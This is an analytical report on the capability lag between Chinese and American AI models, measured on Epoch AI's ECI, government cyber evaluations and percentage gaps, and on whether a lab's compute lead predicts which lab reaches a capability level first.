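The scores Epoch AI had collected by 1 September 2026 show how long Chinese developers took to reach individual levels. This table lists every American model that set a record between September 2024 and February 2026, alongside the first Chinese model to score at least as high.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model to match it | Months later |
|---|---|---|---|
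| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 7.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 3.8 |
| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 9.4 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | Kimi K2.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | GLM-5.1 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3 | 7.1 |
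| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | Kimi K3 | 5.3 |

The average lag is 6.5 months, and it is the same for the first five rows and the last five. On this measure, the lag held steady while the frontier rose by about 20 points.

These forward-looking lags were calculated after the fact, and they vary considerably between rows, mostly because the public sees progress only when a model is released. Kimi K2.5 passed both o3 and o3-pro on the day it came out, so the older model has the longer lag. The table also leaves out levels that no Chinese model had reached. If those take unusually long to match, the recent average will be too low. GPT-5.4 Pro set the next record in March 2026, and nearly six months later no Chinese model had matched it.

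### What counts as catching up

Epoch AI instead calculates its seven-month average by taking the best Chinese model available on each day, measuring how long ago the American frontier was at that level, and averaging over all the days. Until a better Chinese model comes out, the lag grows by a day every day. When Kimi K3 came out on 16 July 2026, it scored slightly higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which was then 5.3 months old. No better Chinese model had appeared by 1 September, so the lag had grown to 6.8 months.

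Analysts also have to choose which American model's release to count from. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than o1-mini, which was 4.3 months old, but lower than o1, which was five weeks old. R1 was therefore between one and four months behind. Epoch AI's minimum of four months matches the longer count.

The measured delay also depends on how close two scores must be to count as a match. In its comparison of countries, Epoch AI treats two models as equal if their scores are within one point. Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, is 0.95 points below o3 on the September 2026 scores. It therefore counts as the first Chinese model to match o3, 6.7 months after o3's release. Without the one-point tolerance, the first was Kimi K2.5, after 9.4 months.

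In a study of open-weight models from January to May 2026, Epoch AI used error bars instead of a fixed tolerance to decide whether a model had caught up with an earlier record holder. It randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times, leaving some out and counting others more than once, and refitted the ECI each time. An open-weight model counted as caught up if it scored higher than the record holder in at least 5% of these refits.

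Kimi K3 came out after the study ended, but it illustrates the 5% rule. It has 157.3 points, compared with 158.6 for GPT-5.4 Pro and 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, Kimi K3 would beat GPT-5.4 Pro in about 29% of the rounds and GPT-5.5 Pro in about 3%. The rule would therefore treat it as level with GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months old when Kimi K3 came out. A rule that required a higher central score would match Kimi K3 only with GPT-5.3 Codex, making the measured delay almost a month longer.

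Over the five months, Epoch AI found that open-weight models were four months behind under the 5% rule and six months behind under the stricter one. The 5% rule favors the follower when scores are uncertain, and scores are more uncertain for models that few people have tested. For example, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scores 143.8, but its 90% interval runs from 140.5 to 157.8. Under the 5% rule, it would probably count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, which scores nine points higher.

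The stricter figure seems to be the better estimate of the typical lag. Open-weight models were on average 8 points below the frontier (90% interval 7 to 11), or nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the lag for open-weight models is a rough guide to the Chinese lag, but the two can differ. In July 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B matched GPT-4o, which had come out ten weeks earlier. The first Chinese model to match GPT-4o came out two months after Llama. This helps explain why Epoch AI had earlier found that open-weight models lagged by an average of only three months between January 2023 and October 2025.

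### Government evaluations

The ECI relies heavily on public benchmarks, which developers can train for. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) runs its own tests and keeps some of them private. It estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind the frontier and performed similarly to GPT-5.

CAISI's method resembles the ECI's, but it uses individual tasks instead of average scores and gives every task the same slope. It weights five domains equally (hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics). On its scale, 400 points mean a tenfold increase in the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800, and GPT-5.5, which came out a day earlier, scores 1,260. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

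The lag is much shorter on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, where V4 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick ones on which V4 Pro did badly. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 96 or 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100%. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which models rewrite programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

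The eight-month estimate is more credible, partly because the ECI implies nearly the same delay. V4 Pro scores 149.2 on it, just below GPT-5's 150. The two measures share some benchmarks, so they aren't fully independent, but a model that did well only on public benchmarks would have done worse on CAISI's private tests.

Two months later, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7, which was two months old, and Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks old. But on PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. The lag changes so much with each release that a fall from eight months to six between two models is too small to establish a trend.

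The evidence that the lag became shorter is better for hacking ability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the leading open-weight models of mid-2026 four to seven months behind the frontier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

The range comes from two kinds of test. The first has 70 tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and models get five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months old. The second is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 computers, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old. AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has only a few such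 simulations. It also says that it probably underestimates open-weight models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

This shorter lag doesn't reflect the frontier's largest recent jump, in April 2026, when Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 sharply raised hacking ability. It comes from comparing GLM-5.2 with earlier models. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. A lag measured by how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level can stay at four months even when the follower will need a year to match the leader's latest jump.

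Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2, but both trailed the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the network attack on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in on ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models achieved it on about 20. The assessment gives no lag in months, and its estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

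### Kimi K3 on three measures

Outside hacking, Kimi K3 looked much closer to the frontier. The day after Moonshot announced it, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). Until then, American AI leaders and policymakers had taken comfort in estimates that China was 6 to 12 months behind.

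Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index. It ranked between Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, and Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, so scaling01 estimated a lag of a month and a half. But Kimi K3 was unusually good for a Chinese model. Lines fitted through each country's best models gave a longer lag of 2.9 months.

On the ECI, scaling01 calculated a preliminary score of 155.5, between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. This score implied a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months, or 6.1 months by the fitted lines. Epoch AI's score on 1 September was almost two points higher but still between the same two models, so the revision hardly affected the 4.4-to-5.3-month range.

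Kimi K3's lag behind American models varied by skill. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, 24 of which tested vision or agent tasks, and reported that the model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of the 35. Someone who wanted a model to design web pages could reasonably say that China had caught up. But on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old, so its lag in mathematics was more than half a year.

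The forward-looking lag was longer. Mythos Preview has no ECI score, so scaling01 estimated one of about 161 by converting its score on Anthropic's own version of the index. If Chinese models stayed on their trend, the first one would reach 161 in March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The uncertainty in the trend gives a range of about 9 to 14 months. On their own trends, Moonshot and Z.ai would each reach 161 in late December 2026, a little under nine months after the announcement.

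Events up to December 2026 are consistent with this forecast. Eight months after the announcement, 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model as good as Mythos to be some months away. The forward-looking lag for this level was therefore already longer than the average in the table above.

### Gaps in per cent

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. In July 2026, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had fallen from 9% in May to 6% in June, after averaging 10 to 15% over the previous year. By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%.

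A percentage difference in scores does not convert to a fixed number of months. On the ECI, Kimi K3 is 3% below Claude Fable 5, while GPT-4, which is more than three years older than Claude Fable 5, is only 22% below it. The percentage also depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary for the ECI. If Epoch AI had subtracted 100 from every score, the scale would be just as valid and the lag in months would be the same, but Kimi K3 would be 8% behind.

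Most benchmarks have a natural zero, but they also have a ceiling. Suppose a follower stays exactly six months behind a leader, which is 7 ECI points at the current pace, and both take a test with the difficulty and slope of WeirdML. The follower's disadvantage shrinks as both improve:

| Leader's ECI | Leader's score | Follower's score | Follower behind by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 59% | 45% | 24% |
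| 170 | 88% | 80% | 8% |
| 185 | 96% | 93% | 3% |

The gap falls from 24% to 3% over two and a half years, though the follower is always at least six months behind. A shrinking percentage gap can therefore mean that the follower is catching up, that the test is getting too easy, or both. Benchmarks with new, harder tasks can suddenly widen the gap again.

In July, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027. Artificial Analysis then changed its tests, including by adding one that measures how often models make things up. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. That is a gap of 28%, seven weeks after China Daily reported one of 3%. New American models explain some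 of the difference between the two figures, but most of it probably came from the choice of tests.

Qian points out that evaluations over the past year consistently showed Chinese models months behind American ones, while people kept describing China as catching up or even winning. Expressing the difference as a percentage probably contributes to this impression, because a 3% gap sounds like almost nothing.

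### Release dates and completion dates

Nearly all these lags run from one public release to another. The lag between the dates when the models were finished is:

lag at completion = lag at release + leader's wait − follower's wait

A lab's wait is the time between finishing a model and releasing it. Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 January and releases it on 1 April, while a Chinese lab finishes an equally good one on 15 September and releases it on 1 October. The releases are six months apart, but the Chinese lab was eight and a half months behind. If both labs wait equally long, the lag between releases needs no correction.

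American labs seem to wait longer than Chinese labs to release their models. ChinaTalk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. It therefore adds about two months to the American lead. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add about a month by itself.

The measured delay depends on when Mythos Preview's capability level is counted as reached. Anthropic's employees had the model six weeks before its limited release on 7 April 2026. GPT-5.5 Pro, the first model at about the same level with a public ECI score, came out on 23 April. These three possible starting dates span almost two months. Because the employees' version may not have been the finished model, scaling01 counted from April.

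The difference was larger for o3. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 but didn't release it until 16 April 2025. Kimi K2.5 reached o3's level 13 months after the announcement and 9.4 months after the release. The announced version may have differed from the released one, so 13 months is an upper estimate.

Completion dates are better for judging what each developer can build and which one first has a model to speed up its own research, while release dates are better for judging when customers or criminals can use a new capability.

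Changes in how long labs wait to release finished models can also hide a trend. If American labs waited one month in 2024 and three months in 2026, and Chinese labs always released at once, a steady public lag would conceal a real lag that had grown by two months. scaling01 suspects that something like this made Kimi K3 look closer to the American frontier than it was, because OpenAI and Anthropic were probably holding back finished models at the time. The top public ECI score did stay flat from Claude Fable 5's release in June to mid-August, although the earlier trend would have raised it by about two points.

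### The position at the end of 2026

By December 2026, the lag in general capability was close to its long-run average. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven, or about nine after correcting for unreleased models. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap between Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. It also cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models were three to six months behind.

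China's lag in general capability, as measured by the ECI, has hardly changed since late 2024, though it was longer when GPT-4 was new. Kimi K3 briefly cut it to about five months. The lag in hacking shrank between 2025 and June 2026, but the American advances of April 2026 may since have lengthened it again. The Artificial Analysis index can't show whether the lag on everyday tasks has grown since July, because its tests have changed since then.

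Tom's Hardware suggests that the lag could grow to as much as nine months, because Chinese labs are losing access to rented chips and American labs have made distillation harder. The models released by early December can't yet confirm this prediction. One early sign in its favour is a Reuters report that Z.ai has postponed releases because it has fewer advanced chips.

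## Cases in which the lab with more compute was not first

Individual models depart from the order predicted by compute more often than countries do. In early 2025, xAI and OpenAI each released a model trained with about 90 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1, but neither scored higher than R1 on the ECI. How much such cases count against the argument that a compute lead decides who is first depends on whether the models were tested in the same way, and whether the comparison uses single training runs or the labs' total compute.

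### Eight models with estimated compute

The training compute estimates in this table come from Epoch AI, which grades its confidence in each. The ECI scores, also from Epoch AI, are dated 1 September 2026 and include 90% intervals. The last column shows whether the tested version was a reasoning model.

| Model | Announced or released | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
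| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Likely | 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | Confident | 139.7 (137.3–140.8) | Yes |
| Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | Likely | 139.1 (136.4–140.3) | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | Likely | 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | Yes |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 3.8 × 10^26 | Likely | 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | No |
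| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | Speculative | 146.9 (145.3–148.5) | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Speculative | 150 (fixed) | Yes |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | Likely | 146.1 (143.6–147.5) | Yes |

The Grok 3 score is for a beta version with no reasoning setting, which developers could use from April 2025. Epoch AI tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet both with and without reasoning but gives it a single score.

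Several of the compute figures could be far off. The estimate for Grok 4 relies largely on xAI's public statements, which Epoch AI describes as often vague. Anthropic has said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which Epoch AI converts to a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. An alternative estimate for GPT-4.5, inferred from its benchmark scores, is a sixth of the one in the table. That method assumes that a model used compute about as efficiently as similar models, so it underestimates the compute of a less efficient one.

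### GPT-4's long lead

GPT-4 fits the argument that more training compute puts a lab first. LLaMA-65B, the largest model Meta had released the month before, used about a fortieth as much training compute and scored 16 points lower. Claude 2, which Anthropic released in July 2023, used perhaps a fifth as much and scored almost 7 points lower. GPT-4 kept first place until February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored slightly higher. Epoch AI believes that Claude 3 Opus used about as much training compute as GPT-4.

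DeepSeek caught up with GPT-4 using much less compute, but later. In May 2024, its V2 model came within a point of GPT-4 on the scores Epoch AI used in an earlier analysis. V2 used about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, a twenty-first of GPT-4's total, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 had fallen 21-fold in 14 months, or about 14-fold a year. This is consistent with studies of many models, which suggest that the compute needed to catch up falls 10- to 20-fold a year.

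### A cheaper way to improve models

In the 18 months after GPT-4's release, the frontier rose by less than 4 ECI points. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that scored 6.6 points above the previous record. Non-reasoning models were gaining 6 points a year, so this was more than a year of progress at their rate. The full o1 added another 6 points in December, and the frontier has since risen by about 14 points a year.

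Reasoning models improved quickly because labs had been spending very little on the kind of training that produces them. Before these models, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, according to Epoch AI. In its example, a model costs $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $2 million of post-training could give the same performance after only $20 million of pretraining, which cuts the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold saving on pretraining is a rough estimate and depends on the benchmark.

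DeepSeek's models also show how little compute the improvement took. DeepSeek-V3, the model underneath R1, took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and has an ECI score of 133.1. Turning it into R1 increased the compute by less than a fifth and raised the score by 6.6 points. Ho and colleagues estimate that ten times the training compute adds about 9 ECI points. At that rate, DeepSeek would have needed about five times the compute to gain 6.6 points by enlarging the training run.

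Reasoning models may not explain the whole speed-up. In Epoch AI's analysis, the best-fitting date for when the frontier began to rise faster is April 2024, five months before o1-mini. The rates of 6 and 14 points a year come from separate lines fitted to non-reasoning and reasoning models, so the difference between them may also reflect other improvements made in the same period. Still, the jump in September 2024 is hard to explain without reasoning models.

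The new method gave labs with less compute an opening, but probably a short one. Epoch AI cites an estimate that labs could increase compute for this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If it starts at 1% of pretraining compute, it reaches 10% after four months and equals pretraining after eight. From then on, another tenfold increase requires much more total compute, which favours labs with more chips. xAI was soon using large amounts of compute for this training. Palazzolo's *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* reports the company's statement that Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for RL as Grok 3.

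### Four models in six weeks

Between 20 January and 27 February 2025, four labs announced DeepSeek-R1, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5 used the most training compute of the four and scored the lowest. In five of the six possible pairs, the model trained with less compute scored higher.

But Epoch AI tested the two large models without reasoning, while the two small ones are reasoning models. Of the two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about eight times as much training compute as R1 and scored 2 points higher. The two large models used almost the same amount, so comparing them shows little about the effect of compute. Most of the apparent reversal therefore comes from comparing models that use a newer method, reasoning, with models that don't.

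Grok 3 and R1 are the most extreme pair. Grok 3 used 88 times as much compute as R1, which should have given xAI a lead of about 22 months if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. But xAI announced Grok 3 four weeks after R1, and their scores are too close to show which model is more capable. Reasoning explains part of the missing lead. Grok 3 mini, a smaller xAI model that has reasoning settings, unlike Grok 3, scores 141.0, slightly higher than both.

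DeepSeek-V3 is a fairer comparison for Grok 3 because neither model uses reasoning. Grok 3 used about 100 times as much compute and scores 6 points higher. At 9 points for each tenfold increase, that much extra compute should have added 18 points, so V3's training was roughly 20 times as efficient by this measure. In July 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2, another non-reasoning model, passed Grok 3 with less than 1% of its compute. xAI seems to have used its compute poorly, although DeepSeek and Moonshot may also have benefited from other labs' published methods and models.

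GPT-4.5 fell short in a different way. It used 18 times as much compute as GPT-4 and scores 11.4 points higher, almost exactly the gain the same estimate predicts from the extra compute. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow extended the trend across eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and also found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as predicted. The extra pretraining compute still helped, but GPT-4.5 shows little sign of benefiting from two years of better methods, unless extra compute helps less at that scale.

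The smaller reasoning model o1 was already 5 points ahead of GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI also thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model from October 2024. He called that "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

OpenAI could in principle have applied its reasoning methods to GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI argues that this would have taken too long. A larger model is slower and more expensive to run through the many attempts that reinforcement learning requires, and OpenAI would have needed more experiments and more good training tasks while Anthropic was winning over programmers. OpenAI instead did more post-training on a smaller model, which became GPT-5.

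The largest training run doesn't always produce the best model, and GPT-4.5 is an example. But OpenAI also made o1, which had the highest ECI score of any model at the time, so GPT-4.5 isn't evidence that a lab with less compute can overtake one with more.

### Grok 4 against GPT-5

Grok 4 and GPT-5 are a better test because both are reasoning models and they came out 29 days apart. Grok 4 used an estimated 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5, more than any other training run known at the time, but it scores 3 points lower. The upper end of the interval for Grok 4's score is 148.5, below GPT-5's score of 150.

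Grok 4 did not set a record when it came out, because OpenAI's o3 had reached the same level almost three months earlier. Epoch AI believes o3 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. If so, Grok 4 used at least eight times as much as o3. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, that much extra compute should have put xAI about 10 months ahead of OpenAI, but xAI was nearly 3 months behind. OpenAI's training would have to be about 14 times as efficient as xAI's to account for the difference.

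Differences of that size aren't extraordinary. If efficiency varies between models as much as in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, one of two equally good developers would beat the other by this much about one time in ten. Epoch AI's compute estimates could also be wrong. But even if its figure for Grok 4 were 2.8 times too high and its figure for GPT-5 2.8 times too low, the two runs would only have been the same size, so Grok 4 probably did use more compute.

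OpenAI had the smaller training run but nearly three times as much total compute as xAI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used chips equivalent to 1.74 million H100s, while xAI used 615,000. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. The extra money presumably went to experiments that helped OpenAI learn how to get more from a smaller run.

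Grok 4 and GPT-5 are strong evidence against using the size of the final training run to predict which lab will reach a capability level first. They are consistent with the argument that the lab with more total compute tends to get there first.

### Five American labs

American labs can all buy the best chips, so comparing them removes the effect of export controls. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of each lab's total compute, including compute used to serve users, and the highest ECI score of any model the lab had released by each of two dates.

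| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (million H100e) | Best model by end of 2025 | Best model by 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 155.1 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Gemini 3 Pro, 153.1 | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 157.1 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Claude Opus 4.5, 150.0 | Claude Fable 5, 162.5 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Llama 4 Maverick, 133.0 | Muse Spark 1.2, 155.2 |
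| xAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Grok 4, 146.9 | Grok 4.6, 156.2 |

At the end of 2025, the labs' order by capability matched their order by compute, except that Meta and xAI were swapped. Only 5 of the 120 possible orders would match as well or better, so the match is unlikely to be chance. However, the uncertainty intervals for the compute estimates overlap so much that the true order by compute could be different.

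**Google** would be a bigger exception if DeepMind used all of the company's chips, but it uses only some of them. Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, nearly three times what OpenAI used, and a lead of that size should have put it about five months ahead. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that about half of Google's machine learning compute goes to its cloud business, which serves outside customers and business users of Gemini. DeepMind shares the rest with systems such as those that recommend content, so it may have had more compute than OpenAI or considerably less.

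Google's models have often been only slightly behind. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out in February 2026, ten weeks after GPT-5.2 Pro, and scored half a point lower. By September Google was about 5 points behind Anthropic, but the newer Gemini models on the ECI were all from the smaller Flash series. Google may not have had more compute than OpenAI, so its record doesn't refute the argument. It does show that knowing how many chips a company owns can tell us little about its AI lab.

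**Anthropic** reached first place with less compute than OpenAI. It spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in both 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI. *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, by taekim, reported that OpenAI emphasized the difference to investors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had acknowledged spending somewhat less than some rivals and described this as prudent.

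By the end of 2025, OpenAI's advantage in total compute was about 1.5 to 1, a lead of less than two months if effective compute grows twelvefold a year. Anthropic's lag was getting shorter. Claude Opus 4.5 matched GPT-5 after 3.6 months, and Claude Opus 4.6 came within a tenth of a point of GPT-5.2 Pro after 1.8 months. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro, which was less than seven weeks old. If scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview is right, Anthropic may have reached roughly GPT-5.5 Pro's level two weeks before OpenAI did.

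Anthropic was also catching up in compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of its compute spending at fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion over the year, an average of $12.5 billion a quarter. Part of Anthropic's new compute came from xAI, which agreed to rent it the entire Colossus 1 data centre, with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips.

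Claude Fable 5's lead over GPT-5.5 Pro was less than one point, and each score has an interval of about six points. When labs are this close in compute, release timing can decide which one is first. Anthropic's rise is consistent with the compute argument, but a lab with 1.5 times its rival's compute isn't guaranteed to stay ahead.

**xAI**, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, used a large cluster to get close to the frontier quickly. It trained Grok 2 on about 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and Grok 3 on about 12 times as much, and Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model above 10^26 FLOP. Two years after the company's founding, its Grok 4 matched an OpenAI model released three months earlier. xAI's training was inefficient, but its scale was enough to overtake many developers with more experience.

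xAI's huge training run wasn't enough to take the lead, and xAI has since fallen further behind. Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, was just below the level OpenAI had reached six months earlier with GPT-5.3 Codex. Given OpenAI's 2.8-to-1 advantage in total compute, the expected lag is about five months. This is what one would expect if a huge training run lets a lab catch up quickly but staying at the frontier takes more total compute.

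Among American labs, **Meta** fits the argument least well. It owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented, though Epoch AI cites estimates that in mid-2025 about half of Meta's compute served recommendation systems for posts and advertising. Given the AI lab's estimated share of that compute, Meta should have been less than three months behind OpenAI. But its best model on the ECI at the end of the year was Llama 4 Maverick, released in April, whose level OpenAI had passed more than 15 months earlier.

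Llama 4 Maverick has almost the same score as DeepSeek-V3 and used about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, two-thirds as much. Meta had enough compute for a frontier model, but its large run failed to produce one. That run trained Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model than Maverick, on an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch AI says that Behemoth didn't clearly outperform rivals' best models and mentions reports that Meta discussed abandoning it.

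Meta then created Meta Superintelligence Labs, promised it industry-leading compute and offered top researchers enormous pay. The lab's first model, Muse Spark, came out in April 2026. It scored almost 20 points higher than Maverick and was less than five months behind the frontier. Compute alone can't have caused the recovery, since Meta already had plenty in 2025, but such a large jump in a year would have been difficult without it.

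The improvement didn't put Meta in the lead. Muse Wonder, which Meta introduced in October 2026, scored 44 points on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for the best Chinese model. Artificial Analysis had not scored the more capable version, Muse Wonder Full, so the real gap may be smaller. Even so, poor use of compute best explains Meta's results since Llama 4, because Meta first produced an unsuccessful model series and then had to rebuild its research team.

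One reversal between countries is also hard to explain by total compute. On 1 September 2026, the best models from Google, Meta and xAI all scored slightly below Moonshot's Kimi K3. At the end of 2025, DeepMind alone had more than half as much compute as ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China, and Moonshot is one of many Chinese companies sharing that total. Kimi K3 led Google's best model by only 0.2 points, so it is safer to call them level, but if total compute decided the order, Moonshot should have been well behind.

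### Selected cases and the full record

A few counterexamples are enough to disprove the claim that the lab with more compute always reaches a capability level first. If Epoch AI's compute estimates are even roughly right, Grok 4 and GPT-5 show that a larger training run doesn't always produce a better model. Meta shows that a lab can have a lot of total compute and still be more than a year behind.

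These cases can't show how often a lab with less compute reaches a capability level first, because people are more likely to write about an upset than about the lab with the most compute releasing the best model. The models with compute estimates are also an unusual sample. xAI has said more about its training runs than most of its rivals have, and Epoch AI's table has no compute estimate for most of the reasoning models that set records. Other labs may have had equally inefficient runs that outsiders don't know about, particularly if they didn't release the results.

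Counting every model that set a record avoids selecting cases to fit a conclusion. From GPT-4's release to 1 September 2026, 18 models set a new record on the ECI. OpenAI made 13 of them, Anthropic 3 and Google 2. OpenAI held first place for 81% of the days, Anthropic for 16% and Google for 3%. These three labs also had the most compute at the end of 2025. Meta and xAI never held first place during the period.

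This count of days in first place favours the compute argument, but it exaggerates small differences, because a lab that is always two months behind gets no days, just like one that is two years behind. DeepMind's share of Google's compute in earlier years is also too uncertain to say whether OpenAI had the most compute throughout.

Success can also bring a lab more compute. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of demand for coding and agent tools. Its spending on compute then reportedly doubled in the second quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion. A lab with good models can afford more chips, so the leading labs would probably have more compute than the others even if compute had contributed less to their lead.

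## What followers gain from the leader's models and data

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage should put the top American labs about 13 months ahead of their Chinese rivals. It thinks Chinese labs recover about 6.5 of those months by distillation, which means training on the outputs of American models. According to ChinaTalk, the institute derived the 13-month figure from how capabilities have risen with compute, and based the 6.5-month figure on limited evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments with R1. That would leave an American lead of 6.5 months, close to the seven-month average lag Epoch AI measures.

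Under the lag formula, these figures assume that effective compute grows about 13-fold a year (G = 13), so a compute ratio of 16 gives a lag of 13 months. Fourfold growth in training compute and a threefold improvement in methods would produce roughly that growth rate. The figures also assume that distillation makes Chinese training four times as efficient (E = 4), which cuts the effective ratio from 16 to 4 and halves the lag. At any growth rate, halving the lag takes an efficiency gain equal to the square root of the compute ratio.

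Epoch AI's guess that distillation narrows a tenfold gap by "several times" is consistent with a fourfold gain. But both estimates rely on the R1 experiments, so they aren't fully independent.

Other estimates are similar. In a report on automated AI research, the Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a "US industry estimate" that countering distillation could add about seven months to the American lead. Hindustan Times quotes Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, who thinks a gap of three to six months could almost double without distillation. The table converts these figures at G = 13 and uses three to six for "several times".

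| Estimate | Months gained by distillation | Equivalent efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for Progress, reported by ChinaTalk | 6.5 | 4-fold |
| US industry, cited by IFP | 7 | 4.5-fold |
| Khan | Just under 3 to 6 | Just under 1.9- to 3.6-fold |
| Epoch AI | 5 to 8 | 3- to 6-fold |

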